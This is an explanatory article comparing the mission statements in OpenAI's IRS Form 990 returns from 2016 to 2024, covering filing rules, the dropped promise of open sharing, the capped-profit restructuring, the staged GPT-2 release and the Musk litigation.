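# How OpenAI's mission statement changed in its IRS filings, 2016 to 2024

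## Form 990 and what a mission statement on it means

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and a nonprofit still heads the group. That nonprofit was called OpenAI Inc. until October 28, 2025, when it became the OpenAI Foundation. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts. In return, it must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. Form 990 is a public information return, mostly about money, pay and governance. Near the top, the organization describes its mission in a few lines.

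OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 carry six different versions of its mission statement. The earliest ended with a promise to share plans and capabilities openly, and the latest is a single sentence. The phrase "safe AI technology" appeared from 2016 to 2023 and the word "safely" only in 2022 and 2023, so neither is on the 2024 return. The significance of these changes depends a good deal on what kind of document Form 990 is.

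### Who files, who signs and who can read it

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), most exempt organizations must file the full form if they took in $200,000 or more during the year or held $500,000 or more in assets at the end of it. OpenAI's nonprofit has always met at least one of these thresholds. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, part of a free database of nonprofit returns, lists revenue of almost $50 million for 2018 and $11,728 for 2021. By 2021 the capped-profit subsidiary, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, was running the business, and the nonprofit had to file because it still held about $20 million in assets. The nonprofit reported 113 employees for 2018 and one for 2024. Because the figures on these forms are the nonprofit's own, a reader can learn very little from them about the business that sells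 ChatGPT.

A corporate officer must sign Form 990. This can be the president, a vice president, the treasurer, the chief accounting officer or another officer authorized to sign at the time. Chris Clark, then chief operating officer and secretary, signed the 2018 return, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page of data from that return. Clark also signed the 2022 return, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed those for 2023 and 2024.

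The signer declares, under penalties of perjury, to have examined the return and its schedules and to believe them "true, correct, and complete." Section 7206 of the tax code makes it a felony to sign a return willfully without believing it true in every material matter, with up to three years in prison. Nonprofit Issues, a publication on nonprofit law, reminds officers that the responsibility stays with them and the organization even when an outside accountant prepared the form. (One did for OpenAI.)

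The usual penalties are much milder. For a late, incomplete or incorrect return, the IRS can fine an organization of the nonprofit's size ($691,271 in receipts in 2024) $25 a day, up to $13,000, at the rates in the 2025 instructions. An organization that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

Section 6104 of the tax code requires both the IRS and the organization to make the return public, except for some information about donors. The organization can provide copies on request or post the return online. The IRS notes that the return is some people's only source of information about a charity and may determine how they view it. ProPublica lists all nine of OpenAI's filings.

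### The two mission lines

Form 990 has two places for the mission, and the IRS asks for slightly different information in each. On Part I, line 1, at the top of the summary page, an organization describes either its mission or its most significant activities for the year, whichever it chooses to highlight. A food bank could use this line to report the number of meals it served and omit its mission.

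Part III, line 1 is stricter. There the IRS wants the mission from the organization's mission statement, or one that its governing body (for a corporation, the board) has adopted in some other way. If the board has never adopted or ratified a mission, the organization must enter "None." Nonprofit Issues also interprets the line as requiring formal action.

OpenAI gave identical text on both mission lines for 2018, 2022, 2023 and 2024. (For 2022, both lines refer the reader to Schedule O, the part of the form for written explanations, where the statement appears twice in full.) By entering a mission on Part III, OpenAI was telling the IRS that its board had adopted or ratified one, but not quite that the board had voted on those exact words. The instruction is to "describe" the mission, which allows a paraphrase. A new wording may therefore reflect a new decision by the board, or it may only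 mean that whoever drafted that year's return put the same mission differently.

The returns give some evidence of how closely OpenAI's board reviewed them. Federal tax law does not require a board to review its Form 990, and an organization can truthfully report that it gave every director a copy even if no director opened it. For 2018, OpenAI described a review by its controller, its chief operating officer and the outside preparer, after which the chief operating officer would take the form to the board's finance committee for approval. The return for 2022 describes a more thorough process, in which the accounting team, the secretary and the preparer go through the form, the secretary presents it, and then "the board reviews and approves the full Form 990."

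The word "safely" was added that year. If the board followed the procedure, it approved a form containing the new word and would have a hard time arguing later that it had never ratified the statement. The case that the board ratified the 2018 wording is weaker, because only a committee had to approve it.

Form 990 has no question about whether an organization's mission has changed since last year. The nearest thing is Part VI, line 4, where an organization reports significant changes to its bylaws and to the document that created it. The IRS lists a change to the organization's "exempt purposes or mission" as an example of a significant change, but this covers only a mission written into those documents. The IRS tells filers to leave out anything the board sets elsewhere by resolution. In its example, an organization whose board rewrites a conflict-of-interest policy without changing the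 bylaws has nothing to report on line 4.

OpenAI's return for 2018 is a case of exactly this. Its mission statement lacks the sentence about open sharing that had closed the statement for 2017, and OpenAI answered "No" on line 4. Both can be right. If the mission text stood outside the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws, OpenAI could drop a sentence from it and owe the IRS no notice. The "No" is a statement about the governing documents, and it would be a mistake to treat it either as a denial that the mission wording had changed or as a sign of concealment. (A change of name gets much more attention. For that, a corporation must attach the amendment to its articles and proof that it filed the amendment with the state.)

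Form 990 has separate lines for reporting changes in structure and in programs. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at Venable, said in the October 2024 ABC News story *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* that OpenAI was required to report changes in its plans and structure on its annual returns, and that it had done so. To see how the mission statement changed, a reader has to compare the returns from different years.

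### What the statement can bind

A charity's purpose and its mission statement are legally distinct, even where their wording overlaps. The charity's governing document sets out its purpose. For OpenAI, that document is the certificate of incorporation filed in Delaware, which must be amended to change the purpose. The mission statement is the board's description of what it intends to do within that purpose.

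*How Purpose and Mission Interplay* (2002), from the National Center for Family Philanthropy, gives the example of Tom, a donor who wants a foundation to pay for research into diabetes and arthritis but worries that his adult children do not care about either. Tom and a lawyer agree to keep the broad purposes in the governing instrument and adopt a narrow mission statement. The mission statement alone would presumably not bind the children for long, since a later board could adopt another. So Tom also signs a new will, which makes the restriction binding by leaving the foundation most of his assets on condition that it use them only to further the mission statement.

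On its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024, OpenAI reports that each of its related organizations, meaning the companies beneath the nonprofit, is "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission." If they are, their own governing documents create that obligation and define "mission," so readers can't determine from line 1 of the tax form what the companies are required to do.

The software developer Simon Willison compared the nine filings in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (February 2026). He was about half right in writing that the mission field has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether an organization is sticking to its mission and deserves to keep its tax exemption.

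To be exempt under section 501(c)(3), an organization must be both organized and operated exclusively for charitable, scientific, educational or other listed purposes. Treasury regulations set a test for each requirement. For the organizational test, the IRS checks whether the organization's articles, meaning the document that created it, limit it to exempt purposes. If they do not, other evidence of its members' intentions cannot make up for it. For the operational test, the IRS checks whether the organization's activities primarily accomplish exempt purposes. Neither test depends on whether a charity has followed the mission statement on its Form 990.

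A charity could move far from its stated mission and keep its tax exemption, provided the new work also served an exempt purpose. It could also follow its mission exactly and still lose the exemption if it did so in a way that enriched insiders. ABC News reported that OpenAI's original application to the IRS described a plan to train an AI agent to solve a wide variety of games. Moving on to language models would not by itself violate OpenAI's stated mission or disqualify it from exemption.

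OpenAI's return for 2022 also omits the mission statement from its explanation of how the charity protected its exemption while running a business through a partnership with investors. According to the return, OpenAI kept control of the partnership, wrote into its terms that exempt purposes take priority over maximizing profits, barred activities that would jeopardize the exemption, and required that contracts with the nonprofit be at arm's length or better.

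The mission statement on a Form 990 can serve as evidence. An IRS examiner can compare it with the charity's accounts and with the longer description of the year's accomplishments on Part III, line 4a. A charity would have to explain spending that was unrelated to either the mission or the accomplishments. An officer also signs the return under penalty of perjury, and that signature could become a serious problem if the officer knew that the board had never adopted the stated mission or had replaced it.

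The officer who signs the Form 990 swears that its description of the mission is true, but does not promise that the mission will stay the same. OpenAI could therefore remove "safely" from the return for 2024 without making the return for 2023 false.

The IRS can tax an organization or revoke its exemption, but state attorneys general are responsible for enforcing a charity's particular purpose. They can go to court to stop directors from using charitable assets for other purposes. The relevant attorneys general for OpenAI are those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. They start from the purpose clause in its certificate of incorporation. That clause has its own history, and changing the mission statement on Form 990 does not change it.

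States can still use the form. They may require a copy for their own reporting, and the file of OpenAI's 2022 return also contains California's Form RRF-1, which charities use to renew their registration with the state's attorney general. A series of signed mission statements could help an attorney general show how OpenAI's board had understood the broadly worded purpose in its certificate of incorporation, or what OpenAI had told the public while it was raising money. A court might or might not find that evidence persuasive.

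### Why the tax year misleads

OpenAI's return for 2024 omits the word "safely," but it does not show that OpenAI dropped the word in that year, because a return is labeled by the year it covers, not the year it is filed. A charity on the calendar year must file by May 15 of the following year, or six months later if it requests an automatic extension on Form 8868. OpenAI's extension for 2022 ran to November 15, 2023. OpenAI filed every return with a known date on the extended deadline or in the three days before it. Altman signed the return for 2024 on Monday, November 17, 2025, the last day allowed because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

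By then a lot had happened that had nothing to do with 2024. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 has "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc" in the box for the filer's name, and the nonprofit took that name ten months after the tax year ended. The accomplishments text shows traces of late editing too. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 mentions a program called "OpenAI Scholars" and describes the nonprofit as the governing body "for all of OpenAI." A year later the same passages read "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and "for all of OpenAI Foundation," which looks very much like a find-and-replace after the renaming. Somebody was probably still working on the text in the three weeks before Altman signed. (This does not date the mission sentence, which OpenAI could have drafted at any point after it finished the previous return.)

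The IRS's rules do not make clear whether the mission on a Form 990 should be the one for the tax year or the one on the date of filing. By default, an organization should give information for the tax year. A few items, such as the website and the principal officer, should instead be current as of the date of filing. The IRS sets no date for the mission, so the default would seem to apply, but the form does not show whether OpenAI read the rules that way.

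The table gives each return's date and a letter for its wording. The date for 2021 comes from the electronic filing header on one of that year's schedules, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022). For the years marked "due," the date is the last day for filing on time with a six-month extension. Small changes in wording get a new letter, as large ones do. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 has its own letter mainly because "benefit humanity" replaced "benefit humanity as a whole."

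| Return for | Signed or submitted | Wording | Main change from the wording before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | due November 15, 2017 | A | (first return) |
| 2017 | due November 15, 2018 | A | none |
| 2018 | November 15, 2019 | B | promise of open sharing gone |
| 2019 | due November 16, 2020 | B | none |
| 2020 | November 15, 2021 | C | "as a whole" gone |
| 2021 | November 15, 2022 | D | OpenAI to build the AI itself |
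| 2022 | due November 15, 2023 | E | "safely" added |
| 2023 | November 13, 2024 | E | none |
| 2024 | November 17, 2025 | F | one sentence, no mention of safety |

The dates give a window for each change. OpenAI introduced each new wording into its filings after finishing the previous return and no later than the day it completed the new one. It added "safely" between November 15, 2022 and, if it filed on time, November 15, 2023. It removed the word between November 13, 2024 and November 17, 2025, a period mostly outside the year printed at the top of the form.

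## The 2016 and 2017 returns and the promise to share openly

OpenAI gave the same mission statement on its 2016 and 2017 returns, and took nearly all of it from text it had already published. The first sentence comes from OpenAI's (2015) launch announcement of December 11, 2015. Most of the other two sentences come from a post on technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published the following June under the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A close paraphrase of the whole statement also appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed to register as a charity in California. The state attorney general's office received that form on August 28, 2017, eleven weeks before the first tax return was due.

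Siviq's data from the 2016 return show the statement on both mission lines, and Willison found no change to it until the 2018 return. The full statement follows, with apostrophes missing as in OpenAI's filing.

| Mission statement, 2016 and 2017 | Earlier OpenAI text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "OpenAIs goal is to advance digital intelligence | December 2015 announcement | nothing |
| in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, | December 2015 announcement | nothing |
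| unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. | December 2015 announcement | nothing |
| We think that artificial intelligence technology will help shape the 21st century, | California form, August 2017 | "We think that" is only on the return |
| and we want to help the world build safe AI technology | June 2016 post | in the post, OpenAI was to build safe AI itself |
| and ensure that AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible. | June 2016 post | almost nothing |
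| Were trying to build AI as part of a larger community, | June 2016 post | nothing |
| and we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." | June 2016 post | "openly" is new |

The statement is cautiously worded, describing OpenAI's goal, what it thinks, what it wants and what it is trying to do. The word "will" appears only in a prediction about the century. Mission statements are usually written this way, but it makes even the sentence about open sharing a promise only in a loose sense.

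### Benefiting humanity without financial return

OpenAI did not define "digital intelligence" on the return. In the announcement, the term seems to mean AI in general, from the narrow systems of 2015 to later ones that might match people at virtually every intellectual task. To "advance" it, OpenAI only had to do useful research, which outsiders could check by reading the papers.

The rest of the goal is much more demanding if taken literally, because "most likely to benefit" is a comparison. If OpenAI could either publish a new training method at once or test it for a year first, and both would probably do some good, its stated goal would require it to choose the one more likely to benefit humanity. To judge whether it had, an outsider would need to know which options OpenAI had weighed and how it had judged their chances, and OpenAI didn't have to report either on Form 990. "As a whole"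 could mean that everyone should gain, or only that the gains should outweigh the losses.

The clause about financial return is the easiest to check because the rest of the form is mostly about money. ProPublica's figures show no revenue from programs, such as fees or sales, in either year. Donations made up 99.8% of OpenAI's $13.8 million revenue in 2016 (nearly all the rest was rent) and all but $110 of its $33.2 million in 2017. The nonprofit had no stock, so it owed no shareholder a profit. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring plans, former employees and legal experts argue that the founders chose a nonprofit for this reason. They quote Altman from 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

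OpenAI still needed money. The announcement listed backers who had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It spent about $40 million in 2016 and 2017 together, or 4% of that sum. The 2016 return lists a $3.75 million loan from Altman for operations and a noncash gift of $3,784,637, valued as a "loan balance." The gift equals the loan plus the $34,637 that OpenAI recorded as interest that year, so Altman apparently forgave the debt. On these figures the clause was accurate, but it describes OpenAI's position at the time and doesn't commit OpenAI to maintaining it.

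### Safe AI and who would build it

In the second sentence, "safe" describes the technology that OpenAI is to help the world build. The statement does not cover how carefully OpenAI should do its own work. A laboratory could run reckless experiments and still help others build safe systems, for example by publishing good safety research.

In the June 2016 post, OpenAI stated its mission more directly as "to build safe AI," with no mention of helping anyone else. The difference is limited, because the last sentence of the tax statement also describes OpenAI as "trying to build AI." However, the tax statement applies the word "safe" to the world's AI and not explicitly to OpenAI's own.

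An outsider had no good way to check whether OpenAI was following the safety clause, because OpenAI gave no standard for what counts as safe and "help" could cover almost any contribution. At most, an outsider could establish whether OpenAI employed people to work on safety.

The statement does not include the word "safely," which appeared in the founding announcement in a sentence that OpenAI left out of the return. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out, including OpenAI's wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website. The copy now on the website has only "as possible," so OpenAI must have edited the announcement at some point.

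"Safely" in that sentence limited how far AI itself should spread. By June 2016 OpenAI was writing about spreading AI's *benefits* instead, and this is the version that reached the IRS. A safety limit makes sense for AI itself, because giving everyone a powerful system could put a dangerous tool in many hands. Sharing a benefit, such as cheaper medicine that an AI system helped to discover, does not carry the same risk, and OpenAI could do it while keeping the system to itself. This may be why OpenAI dropped the limit, though it gave no explanation.

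"Widely" and "evenly" are also separate aims. If a company sold a useful product to a billion people but its owners kept most of the gains, the benefits would be spread widely but not evenly. An outsider could in principle measure both, but OpenAI aimed only for as much of each "as possible" and set no figure that anyone could hold it to.

### Open sharing

The last sentence begins with OpenAI trying to build AI "as part of a larger community." The announcement suggests what this meant, since OpenAI said there that it would "freely collaborate" with people at many institutions and expected to work with companies too. An outsider could look for joint papers or shared events as evidence, but almost any laboratory that publishes research could claim to belong to a community.

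The final clause is more specific. "Along the way" means that OpenAI wanted to share while the work was still going on. "Plans" is clear enough. In the June 2016 post, for example, OpenAI said it intended to build a household robot and train one agent to play many games. "Capabilities" is harder to interpret. Sharing a capability could mean telling people what a system can do or giving them the system, and only the second would require OpenAI to release code.

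On the California form, OpenAI introduced this sentence with "To that end," right after the passage on safe AI and widely shared benefits, which makes openness a means to those ends. If OpenAI came to believe that publishing something would make AI less safe, this version would give it a reason not to publish. The tax return leaves out the connecting words, so open sharing looks like an aim in its own right. The California version is also a little weaker, because OpenAI wrote there that it "hopes" to build AI within a community, while on the tax return it wrote that it is "trying" to.

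OpenAI already expected to keep some things private. An early version of its mission page dates from when it had 60 full-time staff, probably late 2016 or 2017 (the 2016 return counts 52 employees). On that page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit," but it expected to create formal processes, in the long term, for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. Altman had also said in 2016 that OpenAI did not plan to release all of its source code. The mission statement on the returns includes none of these qualifications.

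Anyone could check whether OpenAI was sharing anything by counting its papers and downloading its code, but it was much harder for outsiders to see what it held back.

### The application for tax exemption

OpenAI made firmer statements about openness in its application for tax exemption, which it submitted on September 1, 2016. The IRS approved it on November 3 and made the exemption effective from December 8, 2015, the day OpenAI was incorporated.

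The application, which OpenAI later gave to the Associated Press, contains the first sentence of the mission statement. According to ABC News, which carried the AP's story, OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission of OpenAI." It wrote that it "will regularly release its research results on its website" and would share its software under open source licenses. It intended to make its research freely available to everyone on the same terms. These commitments are much stronger than wanting to share plans and capabilities. They are also stronger than those in the founding announcement, where OpenAI said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and in the 2015 certificate of incorporation, under which OpenAI "will seek to" open-source its technology when applicable.

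OpenAI also told the IRS that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. It could do this and still release its software, because an open source license is permission from the copyright owner for anyone to use the code. But ownership left OpenAI free to decide, for each program, whether to give that permission.

The application also said that OpenAI did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment," and indicated no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organizations. OpenAI later did both. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the AP in 2024 that the mission had stayed the same and that OpenAI had come to see products, many of them free, as the best way to accomplish it. Steinberg, the nonprofit lawyer, thought the application looked typical and saw nothing wrong with OpenAI adopting a structure that the application had not mentioned,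 since the idea may have come later.

The AP's extracts from the application cover openness, commerce and research projects but don't mention safety. The California form is probably the best guide to what OpenAI told the IRS about safety. Its instructions suggest that a charity can normally describe its main activity using material from its exemption application, and OpenAI's answer includes the line about wanting to help the world build safe AI technology. If OpenAI did reuse its application, then in 2016 the IRS read much the same words about safety that OpenAI later put on its returns. Those words would not have committed OpenAI to any particular precautions in its own research.

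### Papers, code and a safety team

OpenAI describes its accomplishments in two sentences on the 2016 return. In the first, it reports that it established a research team, set initial goals and chose its first major projects. In the second, it lists releasing a beta version of OpenAI Gym, producing "nearly half a dozen" research papers, organizing its own machine learning conference, working on infrastructure for deep learning, and building a safety team.

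Three of the five are good evidence of openness. Gym is a collection of standard test environments, such as games, in which researchers can compare the programs they train. By releasing it, OpenAI let other laboratories use the same tests and measure their work against its own. The papers were public, and the conference at least fits the idea of a larger community. OpenAI did not say whether it shared the deep learning infrastructure. Five or so papers is few for an organization that spent $11.2 million that year, but it was the first year, and some of the work was presumably still unpublished.

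The safety team is the only item in the entry that concerns safety. OpenAI reported that it was building the team but gave no results from it. A reader could still infer that OpenAI meant to do safety research itself, which the mission statement does not make clear.

OpenAI continued to release software in 2017. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a list of OpenAI posts that were popular on the technology forum Hacker News, includes two releases from that May: Roboschool, open source software for simulating robots, and Baselines, a set of implementations of known training algorithms for other researchers to build on. The list also includes two August posts about OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2. The word "capabilities" on the return is broad enough to cover both giving people a tool, such as Roboschool, and telling them what a Dota 2 program could do.

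Jack Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described its output to Congress in similar terms in April 2018. His list included new algorithms with their code, new tools that other researchers were using, and work on public policy. Like the accomplishments text, the list is OpenAI's own selection, and it cannot show what OpenAI chose not to release. Still, it is fair to conclude that OpenAI was acting on the sentence about sharing in these years. OpenAI left that sentence out of its return for 2018.

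## The 2018, 2019 and 2020 returns and the end of that promise

For 2018, OpenAI cut the third and last sentence of its mission statement, which contained both the "larger community" and the promise of open sharing. The statement now ended with the words about distributing AI's benefits. Siviq's data from the return show no other changes. OpenAI used the shortened statement again for 2019.

The deleted sentence only described what OpenAI wanted, but it was the only part of the mission statement that covered how OpenAI would treat other researchers. The remaining aims concern results, namely safe AI for the world and benefits for as many people as possible. A laboratory that published nothing could pursue both, for example by advising governments on safety and selling cheap access to its systems. After the deletion, the mission statement gave readers no particular reason to expect OpenAI to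 share its plans, papers or code.

The edit did not withdraw what OpenAI had written about openness in its application for tax exemption and its certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI's accomplishments text for 2016 emphasized a software release and research papers. For 2018, OpenAI listed its Charter, new programs for fellows and scholars, a robot hand that could handle objects, a win over strong Dota 2 players, and testimony to Congress by Jack Clark and Greg Brockman. The 2018 text still described what OpenAI's systems could do, but it did not mention giving any of them away.

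Chris Clark signed OpenAI's 2018 return on November 15, 2019. If OpenAI filed its 2017 return on the last permitted day, in November 2018, it removed the sentence about open sharing at some point in the following twelve months. The 2017 return would then have repeated that sentence seven months after OpenAI published a Charter saying it expected to publish less.

### The capped-profit company

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take money from investors while the nonprofit's board controlled it. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that OpenAI would have to invest billions of dollars. The nonprofit received only $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020.

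OpenAI was discussing a for-profit company before it announced one. In 2017 an OpenAI program beat a top Dota 2 player at an event in Seattle. According to AM 870 The Answer, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk responded by saying they had to find "way more capital." Sutskever also traced the discussion of a for-profit company to that win.

OpenAI LP capped the returns that investors and employees could earn. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Everyone who joined or invested signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

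None of this required OpenAI to keep its research secret, but a company that hopes to earn a return has a reason to keep valuable work to itself, and a charity funded by gifts mostly lacks that reason. The announcement does not commit OpenAI to publishing research or releasing code. It describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, mainly by trying to build it safely and "share the benefits with the world."

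The cut may also have a more mundane explanation. Most of the staff moved to OpenAI LP, and the nonprofit's spending on pay and benefits fell from $15.4 million in 2018 to $615,645 in 2019. By the time Clark signed, "Were trying to build AI" no longer described what the nonprofit itself was doing. This explanation is incomplete because the return covered 2018, when the nonprofit was still building AI, but whoever made the cut may still have had the change in mind in November 2019.

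### GPT-2

A month before it announced the company, OpenAI had withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2, along with its training code and dataset. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described what GPT-2 could do, and OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

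The researchers called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today." They knew others could reproduce the model and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion. They also quoted the Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing.

Outsiders disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse a released model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website fast.ai, made the case for release because few people had argued it carefully, but did not reach a verdict. Its author thought that judging the risk properly would take people from several fields.

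OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May, it published a 345-million-parameter version and shared larger ones with selected partners. It published a 774-million-parameter version in August. It released the full model on November 5, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day.

By then OpenAI had some evidence about the risk. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

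Ten days before Clark signed the return, OpenAI publicly released the GPT-2 model it had been known for withholding, which weakens the case that GPT-2 explains the deletion. The more lasting change was that OpenAI now decided case by case whether to release its models, and it offered GPT-2 as a test case for developers of more powerful ones. An unqualified wish to share capabilities "along the way" fits badly with that approach.

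### Sutskever's email and the reasons for less openness

OpenAI did not explain the edit on the return. It said publicly that it was withholding GPT-2 because spammers and propagandists could misuse it. Sutskever had given a different reason for withholding research in an email to the other founders on January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch.

Internal Tech Emails, a site that reproduces correspondence from technology companies, has the text. Sutskever was discussing an essay about a "hard takeoff," in which an AI system becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. The concern was that, if this can happen and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would let an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware skip the difficult research and build an unsafe AI that takes off. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got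 closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He still favored sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

The argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff. If AI improved gradually, other laboratories and governments would have time to respond to a dangerous system, and published research could help them. The argument also has little to do with GPT-2, which nobody expected to cause a takeoff. Both reasons concern safety rather than money.

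The edit matches Sutskever's distinction almost exactly. OpenAI kept the clause about distributing AI's benefits and removed the one about sharing its plans and capabilities. The cut looks consistent with a view OpenAI's leaders had held from the beginning, though that doesn't show that anyone had the email in mind while preparing the return.

Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk had sued, and offered it as proof that he had understood the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines that release and a later one with emails from the court case.

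The email helps OpenAI against Musk, who received it, but is awkward for OpenAI with the public. When OpenAI registered as a charity in California in August 2017, it stated under penalty of perjury that it wanted to openly share its plans and capabilities "along the way." This was probably true, since it was releasing papers and code at the time. But the phrase suggests sharing until the work is done, and at least some of the founders had already discussed stopping sooner, which a member of the public reading the form could not have known.

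### What donors and the public had been told

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. The Decoder reported that Musk accused Altman of breaking a founding agreement to develop AGI as open source and make it publicly available. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI therefore had to use the money for the purpose Musk intended. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported Molo's claim that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology, "as required by OpenAI's founding charter."

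If Molo meant the 2015 certificate of incorporation, "required" is too strong, because the words "seek to" and "when applicable" left OpenAI's board a lot of discretion. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy raised a more basic objection, that Musk gave his money without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

The court never decided what OpenAI had promised. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict is not evidence either way about the promise.

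Musk was also an unusual donor because he sat on the board until February 2018 and could ask what "open" meant. Other donors had less information. Donors gave the nonprofit almost $97 million from 2016 through 2018, before it filed a return without the sentence on sharing. Some may have relied on OpenAI's public statements about openness, although few people read a tax return before making a gift. Taxpayers had a stake too, because the gifts were tax-deductible. Musk's "Yup" would not resolve a complaint from these donors or taxpayers that OpenAI described openness without the qualifications its founders had in mind.

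### The 2020 edits

OpenAI next changed its mission statement in its 2020 return, which it signed on November 15, 2021. The three changes from the 2018 and 2019 wording were much smaller than the previous ones.

| 2018 and 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|
| "benefit humanity as a whole" | "benefit humanity" |
| "We think that artificial intelligence technology" | "OpenAI believes that artificial intelligence technology" |
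| "and we want to help the world" | "and want to help the world" |

The new second sentence is ungrammatical: "OpenAI believes" needs "wants," not "want." Somebody probably changed the start of the sentence, deleted the second "we" and did not read it through again. The mistake is on both mission lines. (The 2018 accomplishments text has a similar one, about the principles "it uses to execute our mission.")

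OpenAI described much the same review as for 2018, except that the return now went to the full board. It reported that every director had received a copy before filing. Any of these people could have caught the error. The fact that it stayed in the return suggests that nobody was considering each word of this text carefully, so the loss of "as a whole" is weak evidence of a change in policy.

Removing "as a whole" could still have made the goal a little easier to meet. An AI system that made a billion people richer and left everyone else as they were would benefit humanity in the loose sense that a new medicine does. It is more doubtful that it would benefit humanity "as a whole", if the phrase means that everyone should gain.

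However, the next sentence still committed OpenAI to wanting AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible," a more demanding standard that would count against that system anyway. OpenAI had also been using the broader phrase "all of humanity" in public since at least March 2019. The edit didn't change any commitment that outsiders could have held OpenAI to. It was most likely tidying by whoever replaced "We think."

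### Two missions on one return

OpenAI described its mission differently further down the 2020 form, in the text on its accomplishments. It wrote that its advances were moving it toward "achieving its mission, which is the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity." Line 1 also mentions benefiting humanity, but there the goal is to advance "digital intelligence," with no mention of AGI. AGI is a much narrower goal. A laboratory could advance digital intelligence for decades by improving translation software without ever developing AGI.

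The two descriptions also give OpenAI different roles. On line 1, OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI. The accomplishments text describes the mission as developing AI, presumably by OpenAI itself, and does not mention safety, distributing the benefits or financial return. This second description is close to how OpenAI had been describing itself in public, so line 1 was probably out of date. Part III of the form is written as if the board has adopted one mission, but a reader of this return could not tell which it was.

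The accomplishments listed for 2020 begin with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI let approved developers build GPT-3 into their apps through an interface in private beta, but it didn't give them a copy of the model, and it reviewed every app before launch. OpenAI also listed work that kept some of its earlier openness, including Microscope, a collection of visualizations to help researchers understand neural networks, and a scholars program in which each participant finished with an open-source project.

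OpenAI credited the nonprofit with these research results "through its control of" the capped-profit company. But of the $10.9 million in program expenses reported on the same line, $10 million was a grant to a charity called UBI Charitable, and about $250,000 went to other groups, many of them working on civil rights. OpenAI mentioned none of these grants in the accomplishments text.

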